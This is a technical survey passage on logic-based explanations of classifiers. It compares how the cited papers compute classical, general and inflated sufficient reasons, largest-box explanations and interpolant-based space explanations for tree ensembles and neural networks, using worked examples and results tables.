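In the prefix encoding, the number of ones gives the value. The codes for x₁ and x₃ are 000 and 110, so a term that covers both can fix only the last digit, and it also covers 100, the code for x₂. No term expresses "x₁ or x₃", so a program for Boolean prime implicants finds only "x₁" and "x₃" separately. The encoding can express only unbroken ranges, such as "x₂ or x₃", which has a first digit of 1 and a last digit of 0.

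Such a gap occurs in Susan's reason under tree 2, where the condition "type A or O" skips B and AB if the blood types are ordered A, B, AB, O. Choi and colleagues find another in their small decision tree on the numbers X and Y. For the negative decision on X = 10 and Y = −20, one prime implicant is "X is below 2 or at least 6, and Y is below −7".

In the highest-bit encoding, the position of the last 1 gives the value, and 000 stands for x₁. Every combination of digits now has a meaning, but some values have several codes. The condition "x₁ or x₃" covers the codes 000, 010 and 110, and has two Boolean prime implicants. One sets the second digit to 1 and the last to 0, which means "X is x₃", a condition too narrow to be prime. The other sets the first and last digits to 0. It covers x₁ but only one of the two codes for x₃, so it does not correspond to any condition on X.

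### Listing the excluded values

The one-hot encoding has one variable for each value, s₁ to s₄, and exactly one of them is true. People normally write "X is x₁" as s₁, but then "x₁ or x₃" needs an "or", so it is not a term. Choi and colleagues instead write each literal by negating the variables for the values it excludes. "X is x₁ or x₃" becomes ¬s₂ · ¬s₄, and "X is x₁" becomes ¬s₂ · ¬s₃ · ¬s₄.

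This solves the problem because allowing one more value now means dropping one condition. Deleting ¬s₃, an ordinary step in two-valued logic, widens "X is x₁" to "X is x₁ or x₃".

The usual way to enforce the rule that exactly one variable is true, joining it to the formula with "and", gives wrong results here. Suppose that X and Y have three values each and the class is "X is x₁, or Y is y₁". Then "X is x₁" guarantees the class. Its translation excludes x₂ and x₃ but does not restrict Y, so it allows codes in which Y has two values at once. These codes violate the rule, so the translated term does not guarantee the joined formula.

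Choi and colleagues use the rule as an assumption instead. They look for prime implicants of "if the codes are valid, the instance is in the class", which is automatically true of invalid codes. For "X is x₁ or x₃", this formula has four prime implicants:

- s₁
- s₃
- s₂ · s₄
- ¬s₂ · ¬s₄.

The third appears only because it makes the code invalid. Choi and colleagues keep the prime implicants that contain only negations and leave at least one value possible for each feature. Here only the last one meets both conditions, and it translates back to "X is x₁ or x₃". They prove that this procedure finds every prime implicant of the original formula and nothing else.

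To explain a forest's decision, one would encode each tree, join the trees with a majority circuit, and keep the prime implicants that the instance satisfies. Those that are also variable-minimal are the general sufficient reasons. Choi and colleagues did not report experiments with this procedure. Solvers that only search for counterexamples don't need a special encoding, so Izza and Marques-Silva could use the ordinary one-hot encoding.

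### Features with thousands of intervals

Darwiche prefers to work with many-valued features directly, partly because some forests divide a feature into thousands of intervals. Each tree has its own thresholds, and the forest divides a feature at all of them. For example, Izza and Marques-Silva's forest for the "magic" data set has 9,840 nodes in 100 trees. Since each test has two branches, the forest has 4,870 tests on 10 features, an average of almost 500 per feature.

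With the one-hot encoding, a feature with 1,000 intervals needs 1,000 Boolean variables. The rule that no two of them are true covers 499,500 pairs if written out in full. Ji and Darwiche treat the same feature as a single variable. Their algorithms for general reasons need no translation, but they require a class formula in a suitable form, which a forest lacks.

### Searching for the largest box

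A decision can have a great many general reasons, and a person may want only one. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2025), in *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles (Extended Version)*, look for the one that covers the largest share of the input space. They start from the inflated explanation, a classical reason whose single values have been widened as far as possible without changing the decision. A maximum inflated explanation covers at least as much of the input space as any other inflated explanation for the same decision.

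They measure a reason's size by multiplying the shares of each feature's range that it allows. A feature that the reason does not mention counts as 1. In the earlier example of the 42-year-old patient with a BMI of 28, suppose that ages run from 0 to 100 and BMIs from 15 to 45. The reason "18 or over, and a BMI of at least 27" allows 82% of the ages and 60% of the BMIs, so its size is 49%. The reason "40 or over, and a BMI of at least 25" allows 60% and 67%, so its size is 40%, and the first reason is the maximum.

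Izza and colleagues also offer a measure based on the share of the training data in each range, which can reverse the ranking of the two reasons. Suppose that 90% of the patients in the data are 18 or over and 80% are 40 or over, while 40% have a BMI of at least 27 and 60% have one of at least 25. The first reason scores 90% × 40% = 36%, and the second scores 80% × 60% = 48%. Multiplying the shares treats age and BMI as independent, so the score may differ from the proportion of patients who meet the whole condition.

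The search uses two solvers in turn. One proposes the largest box around the instance that earlier counterexamples have not ruled out. The other looks inside the box for an instance with a different decision. If it finds one, every later box must exclude it on at least one feature. A single tree is the simplest case of a forest, so the patient's BMI tree can show how this works:

| Largest remaining box | Size | Counterexample | New requirement |
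|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | age 30, BMI 20 | age ≥ 40 or BMI ≥ 25 |
| BMI ≥ 25 | 67% | age 10, BMI 28 | age ≥ 18 |
| Age ≥ 40 | 60% | age 50, BMI 20 | BMI ≥ 25 |
| Age ≥ 18 and BMI ≥ 25 | 55% | age 30, BMI 26 | age ≥ 40 or BMI ≥ 27 |
| Age ≥ 18 and BMI ≥ 27 | 49% | none | – |

The second counterexample has the same BMI as the patient, so only a limit on age can exclude it. When the search stops, the box is the largest, because the first solver would have returned any larger one earlier. However, the number of rounds can grow exponentially with the number of features and intervals.

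The boxes in this search allow only one interval per feature, so the method would miss a general reason such as "a BMI below 25, or 27 and over", which Choi and colleagues' encoding can express.

### Whether the largest box must be variable-minimal

By definition, the features of an inflated explanation must form a classical reason, so no box with an unnecessary feature qualifies. If literals could have gaps, a maximum inflated explanation would be the largest of the general sufficient reasons.

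The algorithm does not enforce this requirement. It stops as soon as the box contains no counterexample, without checking whether fewer of the instance's own values would be enough. In Ji and Darwiche's example with X, Y and Z, if all values take up equal shares of the range, the algorithm returns the larger, three-feature term that condition 2 rejects. It therefore finds the largest box overall, even when a smaller box would use fewer features.

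### Gains and running times

Izza and colleagues tested the search on 12 data sets, all with numeric features, and explained 25 decisions for each. They left out categorical features such as blood type, because their measure gives every value of such a feature the same size. For comparison, they computed ordinary inflated explanations without looking for the largest. The table shows averages for random forests on seven of the data sets.

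| Data set | Coverage, ordinary | Coverage, largest | Seconds, ordinary | Seconds, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bupa | 0.4% | 4.2% | 0.15 | 13 |
| ann-thyroid | 2.6% | 8.9% | 0.41 | 2.2 |
| appendicitis | 5.3% | 18.4% | 0.16 | 97 |
| banknote | 11.8% | 24.1% | 0.12 | 21 |
| wine-recog | 1.5% | 3.5% | 0.27 | 196 |
| iris | 9.7% | 9.9% | 0.20 | 0.6 |
| car | 52.4% | 53.6% | 0.21 | 0.1 |

On six of the 12 data sets, the largest boxes covered at least twice as much on average as the ordinary ones. For single decisions the difference was sometimes much larger, exceeding a factor of 6,000 in one case from the "ecoli" data. On "iris" and "car", the largest boxes covered barely more than the ordinary ones.

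The running times depend heavily on the solver that proposes the boxes. Izza and colleagues set a limit of 15 minutes for each of the 300 decisions. The first version, with a separate Boolean variable for every possible range of every feature, ran out of time on 68 of them. The second, with variables for the lower and upper limits of the ranges, ran out of time on 34. They then rewrote the second version as inequalities for Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, which finished all 300.

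They also tested boosted trees, in which each tree adds a weight to the score of one class and the model predicts the class with the highest total. Here the largest boxes covered at least twice as much as the ordinary ones on five of the 12 data sets. The biggest gain was on "ann-thyroid", where coverage rose from 1.3% to 17.8%, at an average of 1.6 seconds per decision.

These percentages measure the volume of the input space, much of which may contain no real cases. In *On the Computation of Example-Based Abductive Explanations for Random Forests*, Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues (2024) instead have the user supply a set of reference instances, and require the explanation to cover enough of them. The guarantee still holds for all inputs. The coverage requirement raises the complexity to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, the same level as Cooper and Amgoud's coverage test.

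Larger models are slow to explain even when the explanations fix single values. Hu, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Efficient Explanations for Rule Ensembles*, explained boosted trees that classify images of handwritten digits. An established solver-based method took more than 3,000 seconds per image on average. Replacing the trees with sets of weighted if-then rules cut this to about 1,000 seconds for the more accurate models and 25 seconds for the less accurate ones. A search for the largest box would probably take longer, because it needs similar checks and has many possible ranges for each pixel.

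## A grading rule: widening a classical reason one feature at a time

The search for the largest box can take very many rounds. It is usually faster to compute one classical reason and widen its values one feature at a time, without seeking the best result. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023) proposed this method in *Delivering Inflated Explanations* and called its results "inflated explanations".

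Their main example is a rule for grading students. Each student has marks from 0 to 10 for a quiz, an exam, homework and an optional research project, which counts as 0 for anyone who skips it. The final score is the larger of two numbers:

- the coursework score, 0.3 × quiz + 0.6 × exam + 0.1 × homework
- the project mark.

A final score of at least 9 earns an A, at least 7 a B, and at least 5 a C. Suppose a student scores 5 on the quiz, 10 on the exam, 5 on the homework and 8 on the project. The coursework score is 1.5 + 6 + 0.5 = 8, the same as the project mark, so the grade is B.

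### From two marks to two ranges

Any reason for this B must include the project mark, because a 10 for the project would earn an A. It must also include the quiz mark, because a 10 in the quiz would raise the coursework score to 9.5. These two marks are enough. With 5 in the quiz, the coursework score cannot exceed 1.5 + 6 + 1 = 8.5, and the 8 for the project rules out anything below a B. The only classical reason is therefore

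- quiz = 5 and project = 8.

Izza and colleagues say that going through the marks in a different order would give a different reason. That is often true, but not for this student, since every reason must include both marks.

Now widen the quiz mark, with the project still at 8 and the exam and homework free to take any value. Full marks in the exam and homework contribute 7 points, so the quiz may rise as long as 0.3 × quiz stays below 2, which means a mark below 6.67. It may fall all the way to 0, because the project alone secures the B. The project mark can then rise to anything below 9. It can fall to 7 but no further, since a student with low marks elsewhere would then get a C or worse. The result is

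- quiz < 6.67 and 7 ≤ project < 9.

Starting with the project gives the same ranges, because neither range depends on the other mark. If all combinations of marks are equally likely, 13% meet this condition, out of the 31% that earn a B. The condition leaves out students who earn the B through coursework with a project mark below 7, although this student's coursework would also have been enough.

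### The check at each step

The algorithm finds these limits by trial. For a feature with ordered values, it first checks whether the range can extend to the highest possible value. If not, it raises the upper limit one fixed step at a time until a check fails, then returns to the last limit that passed. It finds the lower limit the same way.

Each check asks whether all inputs within the current ranges get the same class, whatever values the remaining features take. For a random forest, this requires a call to a solver. For the grading rule, it is enough to grade two students, one with the highest marks that the ranges allow and one with the lowest, because a higher mark never lowers the grade. With a step of 0.2, some of the checks for the quiz are:

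| Quiz range | Highest possible coursework score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 10 | 10.00 | fails |
| 5 to 5.2 | 8.56 | passes |
| 5 to 6.6 | 8.98 | passes |
| 5 to 6.8 | 9.04 | fails |
| 0 to 6.6 | 8.98 | passes |

The algorithm takes 24 checks to return a quiz mark from 0 to 6.6 and a project mark from 7 to 8.8, slightly narrower than the exact ranges. A step of 0.01 comes closer to the exact limits but takes 372 checks. A step of 2 takes only seven, but it overshoots the limits and returns "quiz from 0 to 5, and project = 8". Izza and colleagues suggest a coarse step followed by a fine one, or a binary search, which works because if a range passes, so does every narrower range within it.

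For a categorical feature, the algorithm starts with the instance's value and tries to add each of the others. Izza and colleagues illustrate this with a rule for accident risk that divides drivers into adult, junior and senior. Adults are never a risk. Junior and senior drivers are a risk if their car is red, blue, green or black, but not if it is silver or white. For a junior driver with a red car, the classical reason is "junior, and red". The algorithm can add "senior" to "junior", but not "adult". It can then add blue, green and black to red. The final condition, "junior or senior, and red, blue, green or black", covers all eight risky combinations.

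The algorithm can try the colours in any order and get the same result. A box passes the check exactly when the part of it belonging to each colour passes, so whether black can be added does not depend on whether blue has been. The same is true for the values of any single feature once the ranges of the others are fixed.

### Why the starting point has to be minimal

Izza and colleagues start from a classical reason because this saves time. They add that the algorithm could instead start from all the features. Any feature that widened to its full range would drop out, and the remaining features would form a classical reason.

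The grading rule is a counterexample to this. Start from all four of the student's marks and widen the project first. The coursework score is fixed at 8, so the project mark can be anything below 9. The quiz can then range from 1.67 to just below 8.33. After that, neither of the other marks can move. Any lower mark in the exam or homework would allow a C, and a higher mark in homework would allow an A. The result is

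- project < 9, and 1.67 ≤ quiz < 8.33, and exam = 10, and homework = 5.

No feature has dropped out, although the quiz and project marks alone would have been enough. This box cannot be widened, so it meets condition 1 in the definition of a general sufficient reason, but it fails condition 2 because it uses more features than necessary.

A similar slip probably explains an inconsistency in Izza and colleagues' examples. One example starts from the quiz, exam and project marks, which is one mark too many, and another gives the quiz range as 3.4 to 6.6. That range would be right if the exam mark had to be 10 and the project mark could be anything below 9. If the exam mark can take any value, the lower limit for the quiz is 0.

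### A widened classical reason is a general sufficient reason

When the algorithm starts from a classical reason and all features are categorical, it always returns a general sufficient reason. The proof of Ji and Darwiche's Proposition 9 shows this for any classical reason widened as far as the class allows. We still need to check that one pass through the features widens it that far. Let τ be the widened term.

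1. No further value can join a literal in τ. The algorithm rejected each missing value because of some input with that value and a different class. Since then the other literals can only have grown, so adding the value now would still admit that input.
2. τ is therefore a weakest term that guarantees the class. A weaker term would allow everything that τ allows and at least one more value of some feature. Adding just that value to τ would then be safe, which contradicts step 1.

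Every general sufficient reason is also a fully widened classical reason, so for categorical features, inflated explanations and general sufficient reasons are the same terms.

With ordered features, the algorithm may not reach a general sufficient reason. Like the search for the largest box, it allows only one range per feature, so it cannot find a condition with a gap. It may also stop up to one step before the true limit. Gaps cannot occur in the grading rule, because the grade never falls as the quiz mark rises. If two marks are safe, so is every mark between them. The exact ranges above are therefore the student's only general sufficient reason.

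### What the order of features can miss

The definitions agree, but the algorithm cannot reach every term they allow. Suppose features X and Y have four values each, and the table shows which combinations get "yes". The instance is x₁ · y₁.

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | yes | yes | yes | no |
| x₂ | yes | yes | no | no |
| x₃ | yes | no | no | no |
| x₄ | no | no | no | no |

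The only classical reason is x₁ · y₁, since neither value is enough alone. If the algorithm widens X first, it adds x₂ and x₃, and Y has to stay at y₁. If it widens Y first, it adds y₂ and y₃, and X has to stay at x₁. Either way, the box has three cells. Neither order produces x₁₂ · y₁₂, which has four cells and is also a general sufficient reason.

The gap grows with the number of values per feature. With ten values per feature, the same staircase has nine general sufficient reasons. The algorithm can find only the two smallest, which cover nine cells each, while the largest covers 25. The earlier example of the 42-year-old with a BMI of 28 had only two general reasons, and each order of widening the features found one of them.

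The algorithm misses the middle boxes because it finishes with one feature before it starts on the next. If it could alternate between features, it might add x₂, then y₂, and arrive at x₁₂ · y₁₂. Every general sufficient reason can be reached this way by trying the values it allows before any others. Each of those values passes, because the box is still inside the reason, and every other value then fails.

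Izza and colleagues acknowledge that the order of features can matter a great deal, but do not say how to choose it. They also expected that guaranteeing the best possible widening would make the problem harder. Their later search for the largest box gives this guarantee but takes longer to run.

### What would change the grade

Izza and colleagues also add sets of values to contrastive explanations. An inflated contrastive explanation lists some features to change and a set of new values for each. At least one choice of values from these sets must change the class while the other features stay the same.

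They prove that these contrastive explanations and the inflated sufficient explanations determine each other. Any explanation of one kind shares a feature with any explanation of the other, and their sets of values for that feature do not overlap. For the student with a B, the range "quiz below 6.67" therefore gives the contrastive explanation "change the quiz mark to 6.67 or more".

This is correct by the definition but could mislead the student. A quiz mark of 7 would raise the coursework score only to 8.6, which is still a B. The student's general necessary reasons, "quiz < 8.33" and "project < 9", are more precise because every change that violates one of them alters the grade. With the other marks unchanged, a quiz mark of 8.33 or more earns an A.

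The two limits for the quiz differ because they depend on how far the homework mark can rise. With a quiz mark below 6.67, the student keeps the B even if the homework mark rises to 10. With a quiz mark between 6.67 and 8.33, the student keeps the B only if the homework mark doesn't rise too far.

### How far the ranges grew in practice

In 2023, Izza and colleagues tested the algorithm on random forests for 38 public data sets. Each forest had 100 trees, with depths from 3 to 10. For each input in a random sample, they computed one classical reason and widened it, using a solver for the checks. The forests test each numeric feature against a finite list of thresholds, so the algorithm could add whole intervals and needed no step size.

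The table shows averages for seven of the data sets. The last column comes from the 2024 version of *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, which also measures how much the coverage grew.

| Data set | Features in the reason | Values or intervals added | Seconds, classical | Seconds, widened | Growth in coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lending | 2.2 | 1.7 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 7 times |
| iris | 2.2 | 20.7 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 900 times |
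| banknote | 2.2 | 156.6 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 60,000 times |
| magic | 6.3 | 831.7 | 0.25 | 6.84 | 8 × 10¹⁷ times |
| vowel | 7.7 | 401.5 | 1.28 | 28.05 | 4 × 10¹⁵ times |
| wpbc | 19.9 | 211.2 | 0.80 | 144.48 | 10²⁷ times |
| sonar | 35.9 | 242.8 | 0.11 | 4.10 | 3 × 10³⁵ times |

Izza and colleagues describe the number of added intervals as the growth of each feature's set, but it must be the total for the whole explanation. The sonar forest has only 1,257 tests, so 36 features could not each have gained 243 intervals. A total of 243 is about seven per feature.

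The algorithm added nothing in three of the 38 data sets because all their features have two values, so a classical reason is already a general one. Computing a widened explanation took about seven seconds on average over all the data sets, but half of that average comes from "wpbc" alone.

The growth in coverage is less impressive than it looks. It is the product of the growth in every range in the explanation, so it becomes enormous when there are many features. The classical reasons also cover almost nothing to begin with, because they fix dozens of features to single intervals. A box can grow by a factor of 10³⁵ and still contain no real case other than the one it explains.

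### Replacing the steps with optimisation

*Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha, 2026) gives two methods for numeric features that have no list of thresholds to divide them into intervals. The first, Onestep, needs no step size. For each limit, it solves one optimisation problem, instead of running a series of checks, to find the nearest value at which the class could change. It then sets the limit just short of that value. In the grading rule, it would find that 6.67 is the lowest quiz mark above 5 that allows an A for some exam and homework marks.

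Onestep still widens each feature fully before moving to the next. Suppose a classifier gives "yes" when two numbers from 0 to 20 add up to at most 10. In the instance being explained, both numbers are 0. The classical reason must include both numbers, because either could exceed 10 if left free. Onestep lets the first number rise to 10, and the second can then only be 0.

The second method, Twostep, deals with this by making two passes. In the first, it finds each limit but keeps only part of the extension, such as half. In the second, it widens every range as far as possible from there. In the example, the first pass finds that the first number could rise to 10 and keeps 5, then finds that the second could rise to 5 and keeps 2.5. In the second pass, the first number can rise to 7.5, while the second stays at 2.5. Twostep avoids the worst result but doesn't find the largest possible box,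 which would let both numbers rise to 5.

Rocha Filho and colleagues give an example from data on irises. The classifier identifies a flower as the species setosa. Its sepals are 3.4 cm wide, and its petals are 1.4 cm long and 0.3 cm wide.

| Condition (cm) | Onestep | Twostep |
|---|---|---|
| Sepal width | 2.51 to 4.40 | 2.84 to 4.40 |
| Petal length | 1.00 to 1.40 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
| Petal width | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.10 to 0.38 |
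| Flowers covered, out of 150 | 8 | 13 |

Onestep widens the sepal range first, after which neither petal measurement can exceed the flower's own value. Twostep makes the sepal range slightly narrower, so both petal ranges can be wider.

They compared the methods on 12 data sets, using two kinds of classifier: a linear support vector machine, which compares a weighted sum of the features with a threshold, and a small neural network. The table gives the average number of data set instances that an explanation covers, first for Onestep and then for Twostep with a quarter of each extension kept.

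| Data set | Features | Instances | Linear classifier | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4 | 150 | 30.4 / 35.0 | 19.6 / 21.8 |
| Banknote | 4 | 1,372 | 36.0 / 49.6 | 25.2 / 33.3 |
| User knowledge | 5 | 403 | 38.3 / 37.8 | 12.9 / 13.9 |
| Pima (diabetes) | 8 | 768 | 12.1 / 15.5 | 7.4 / 8.9 |
| Glass | 9 | 214 | 24.7 / 26.2 | 1.5 / 2.5 |
| Wine | 13 | 178 | 1.2 / 1.2 | 1.0 / 1.0 |
| Ionosphere | 34 | 351 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 |

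The largest gain Rocha Filho and colleagues report, 72.6%, comes from the neural network for "glass", where average coverage rose from 1.46 instances to 2.52. They acknowledge that for data sets with many features, most explanations covered only the instance they explained, whichever method produced them. They also point out that starting from one minimal reason can miss another with fewer features, which might cover more instances.

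Both methods took less than 0.15 seconds on average for the linear classifiers. For the neural networks, Onestep took up to 1.9 seconds and Twostep up to 5. The experiments used Onestep in place of the 2023 algorithm, on the grounds that Onestep is faster and does not overshoot. The argument about speed is plausible, but an algorithm that stops short on the first feature leaves more room for the others, so it may sometimes cover more than Onestep does.

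### Whether people understand ranges better

The case for ranges rests on the assumption that people learn more from them. Izza and colleagues argue that it is more insightful to hear that a patient's height is between 1.75 and 1.84 metres than that it is 1.825 metres. Rocha Filho and colleagues make the same argument with height and age. Neither team tested this assumption on people, and there seems to be no published study comparing sufficient reasons that use ranges with those that use single values.

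The closest evidence comes from *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), a study in which participants saw the features of houses, an AI's price predictions and explanations of them. Some received interval-based counterfactual explanations, which describe changes that would lead to a different prediction. They scored significantly better than a control group and took about as long. This comparison does not show that intervals are better than single values, and counterfactual explanations are closer to necessary reasons than to sufficient ones.

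Two other studies give indirect and conflicting evidence. In *Features of Explainability* (2022), participants were more accurate on categorical features than on continuous ones. The number of different values a feature took seemed to matter more than its type. A range might therefore help by replacing many values with two possibilities, inside and outside, but the experiment did not test this.

*Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (2024) describes a preliminary study in which 80 computer science students had trouble applying what they had learned about numeric features to new cases, partly because the thresholds varied from case to case and were hard to remember. The researchers switched to a data set with mostly categorical features.

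The limits in a general sufficient reason vary in the same way. Another student with a B has 9 in the quiz, 5 in the exam, 5 in homework and 8 for the project. This student's only general sufficient reason is "exam < 8.33, and 7 ≤ project < 9". The grading rule is the same, but this reason has a limit for the exam instead of the first student's limit for the quiz.

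## Neural networks: regions that need not be boxes

The neural network in Darwiche's digit example classifies an image as a 0 whenever three particular pixels out of 256 are white. The example comes from *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020). Every pixel is black or white and every neuron outputs 0 or 1, so each neuron computes a logical formula. For example, suppose a neuron with inputs A, B and C outputs 1 when 1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C is at least 0.52. If C is 0, either A or B is enough. If C is 1, both A and B must be 1. Connecting the neurons' formulas gives a formula for the whole network. A program then converts this formula into a circuit that allows fast searches for explanations. The circuit for this network had 5,900 nodes.

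The network was 98.74% accurate, but the three-pixel reason makes it easy to fool. Shi and colleagues kept the three white pixels and filled in the other 253 so that the image looked like a 1. The network still classified it as a 0. They conclude that the network had learned only which pixels best separate the training images, not the conceptual difference between the digits.

Since each pixel has only two values, a general sufficient reason would add nothing here.

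The conversion to a circuit also becomes harder as the weights become more precise. Shi and colleagues tested this on single neurons with 256 inputs. Two-digit weights were enough for 98.6% accuracy, but with five-digit weights the program ran out of memory every time.

### Inputs without thresholds

Most networks take numbers as inputs, and their neurons output numbers too. A common type of neuron, the ReLU, computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For such a network, a classical reason fixes continuous features at exact values, so it covers almost none of the possible inputs.

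Ranges would cover more, but a network, unlike a decision tree, does not supply thresholds for them. The earlier classifier gives "yes" when two numbers from 0 to 20 add up to at most 10. If the second number is 5.95, changing the first from 4 to 4.1 changes the decision from "yes" to "no". For any two different values of the first number between 0 and 10, there is a second number that makes the decisions differ, so no finite set of intervals preserves every decision.

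The instance in which both numbers are 0 also has infinitely many general sufficient reasons. For every a from 0 to 10, one of them is "the first number is at most a, and the second is at most 10 − a". Even the largest of these boxes covers only half of the "yes" region, which is a triangle. The condition "the two numbers add up to at most 10" covers all of it, but is not a term, because it relates two features instead of restricting each one separately.

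### From a proof to a region

Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025) allow such conditions in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*. They define a space explanation as any logical formula that guarantees a class for all inputs that satisfy it. To find one for a given instance, they use a solver that can reason about linear inequalities:

1. Write a formula stating that the input is the instance, or that it lies in a region already known to guarantee the class.
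2. Write a second formula stating that the network gives the input a different class. This formula contains the network's weights, the allowed range of each feature and the calculation in each neuron.
3. Have the solver prove that the two formulas cannot both be true.
4. Extract from the proof a formula that follows from the first, contradicts the second and uses only the variables that the two have in common.

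Logicians call the result of step 4 a Craig interpolant. It is true of the instance because it follows from the first formula, and it guarantees the class because it contradicts the second. It contains no neuron variables because the two formulas share only the input features. Unlike a general sufficient reason, an interpolant need not be a term or as weak as possible.

### A network with two features

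Labbaf and colleagues illustrate their method on a small network with three features. If the third is fixed at 0, two features remain, x₁ and x₂, which range from 0 to 4. The network has two hidden neurons:

- h₁ = max(0, 2x₁)
- h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

It chooses class 1 if h₁ is at least 4h₂, and class 2 otherwise. For the instance x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1, the neurons output 4 and 0, so the class is 1. One way to prove that the instance cannot be in class 2 is as follows:

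1. Class 2 requires h₁ < 4h₂.
2. Since h₁ is never negative, h₂ must be positive.
3. h₂ is positive only if x₂ − x₁ is above 0.
4. For the instance, x₂ − x₁ is −1, which is a contradiction.

The proof uses the facts that x₂ − x₁ equals −1 for the instance and is above 0 for every input in class 2. Any upper limit on x₂ − x₁ from −1 to 0 therefore separates the instance from class 2 and gives an interpolant. Some algorithms stay close to the instance and return x₂ ≤ x₁ − 1, while others go as far as the proof allows and return x₂ ≤ x₁.

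A different proof can give a larger region. The first proof used only h₁ ≥ 0, but h₁ is also at least 2x₁. Class 2 therefore requires 2x₁ < 4(x₂ − x₁), which simplifies to x₂ > 1.5x₁. With this proof, the bolder algorithm returns x₂ ≤ 1.5x₁.

| Condition | Source | Share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1 | classical reason | 0% |
| x₁ ≥ 2 and x₂ ≤ 3 | largest general sufficient reason | 38% |
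| x₂ ≤ x₁ − 1 | first proof, cautious | 28% |
| x₂ ≤ x₁ | first proof, bold | 50% |
| x₂ ≤ 1.5x₁ | second proof, bold | 67% |

The condition x₂ ≤ x₁ covers more than the largest box, but it does not contain the box. The input x₁ = 2, x₂ = 3 is in the box but violates the condition, while x₁ = x₂ = 4 satisfies the condition but is outside the box. No general sufficient reason for this instance could cover x₁ = x₂ = 4, because a box that contains both this input and the instance also contains x₁ = 2, x₂ = 4, which is in class 2. The general reason need not be a box, but it also excludes x₁ = x₂ = 4.

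The last condition in the table is true of every input in class 1, so it is the class formula, which Darwiche considers a trivial explanation. The definition of a space explanation permits this because it does not require the explanation to be connected to the instance. In practice, step 1 provides the connection, and in larger networks the region is usually much smaller than the whole class.

One can also combine the two approaches by using a box in step 1. If the solver starts from the largest box in the table, even the cautious algorithm returns x₂ ≤ 1.5x₁, because a corner of the box already touches the boundary between the classes.

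### Results on trained networks

Labbaf and colleagues tested the method on three networks. The table shows averages for a fairly aggressive interpolation algorithm they call "weak" because it produces logically weak formulas.

| | Heart attack risk | Obesity | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 13 | 15 | 784 |
| Classes | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Neurons in each hidden layer | 50 | 10, 20, 10 | 200 |
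| Instances explained | 303 | 50 | 50 |
| Inequalities in an explanation | 51 | 46 | 209 |
| Seconds per explanation | 0.04 | 0.30 | 10.4 |

For the heart attack network, they also computed classical reasons and widened these into intervals, as in an inflated explanation. They call a feature "relaxed" if the explanation does not fix it at its original value.

| | Features relaxed | Inequalities | Solver calls | Seconds |
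|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical reason | 38% | 8.1 | 13 | 0.08 |
| Widened to intervals | 79% | 9.3 | 40.4 | 0.53 |
| Space explanation | 100% | 51.0 | 1 | 0.04 |

The space explanation was the fastest to compute because it needs only one proof, whereas the other methods check features one at a time. For networks with two hidden layers of 50 neurons that classified images of digits, its running time stayed fairly stable as the number of pixels grew from 100 to 2,500. Over the same range, the time for VeriX, a program that finds classical-style reasons for networks, rose steeply. Adding layers slowed the space explanation more than it slowed VeriX.

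Labbaf and colleagues conclude that their explanations are more general than existing ones, but this evidence only partly supports that. A feature counts as relaxed however little its value can move. They also wrote the interval program themselves and strictly limited how many times it could try to widen a range. In a direct comparison, the interval region and the space explanation for the same patient consistently overlapped, but neither contained the other. The clearest gain came from applying interpolation to the interval explanation. The resulting region always contained the original box and more, and this took 2.5 seconds on average.

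### What is lost without boxes

A linear inequality can express a trade-off that separate ranges can only approximate. In the heart attack network, Labbaf and colleagues found boundaries that depend jointly on a patient's age and cholesterol level. General sufficient reasons could describe such a boundary only as a series of steps, each with its own box.

However, a space explanation need not be minimal. Labbaf and colleagues can shorten one by removing inequalities until removing any more would lose the guarantee. For the heart attack network, applying this to explanations from a more cautious algorithm cut the average from 51 inequalities to 3.8, but took 17 seconds instead of 0.04. For the other two networks, it exceeded the limit of two hours per data set.

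A shortened explanation may still use more features than the decision needs, because a single inequality can mention all 13. It may also be narrower than necessary. In the small network, the single inequality x₂ ≤ x₁ − 1 cannot be removed, but it can be loosened to x₂ ≤ x₁. Conditions 1 and 2 in the definition of a general sufficient reason rule out both problems, at least among terms.

Like path explanations for decision trees, space explanations depend on more than the function that the classifier computes. The solver may find different proofs, and hence different regions, for two networks that agree on every input. Different algorithms also derive different regions from the same proof. Of the algorithms that Labbaf and colleagues tested, the one that generalized least left every feature fixed at its original value, so its explanation covered only the instance itself. The one that generalized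 most produced an average of 67,331 inequalities per digit.

Nobody can read a formula of that length, and Labbaf and colleagues acknowledge that even the ordinary ones are too complicated. They suggest looking at two features at a time. One option is to fix all the others at the instance's values and plot the remaining region. For example, if an explanation consists of 2x₁ + x₃ ≥ 7 and x₁ − x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2, and the instance has x₃ = 1, the region to plot is x₁ ≥ 3 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 1. Such a plot is easy to read and often follows the boundary between the classes closely, but it shows little about what happens when the other features change. A general sufficient reason doesn't have this problem, because a reader can check each range without considering the others.

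### Deeper networks

Each ReLU neuron has two phases, in which it outputs either its weighted sum or 0. The solver may have to consider a huge number of phase combinations, which is why depth slows it down so much. Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026) reduce this number in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*. They fix some or all neurons in the phases those neurons have for the instance, and add the conditions for those phases to the explanation so that the guarantee still holds.

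In the small network, h₁ is positive for the instance and h₂ is 0. Fixing both phases adds the conditions x₁ > 0 and x₂ ≤ x₁. Within this region h₂ is always 0, so the class is always 1 and the explanation needs no further conditions. The region is larger than x₂ ≤ x₁ − 1, which the cautious algorithm returned without fixing any neurons.

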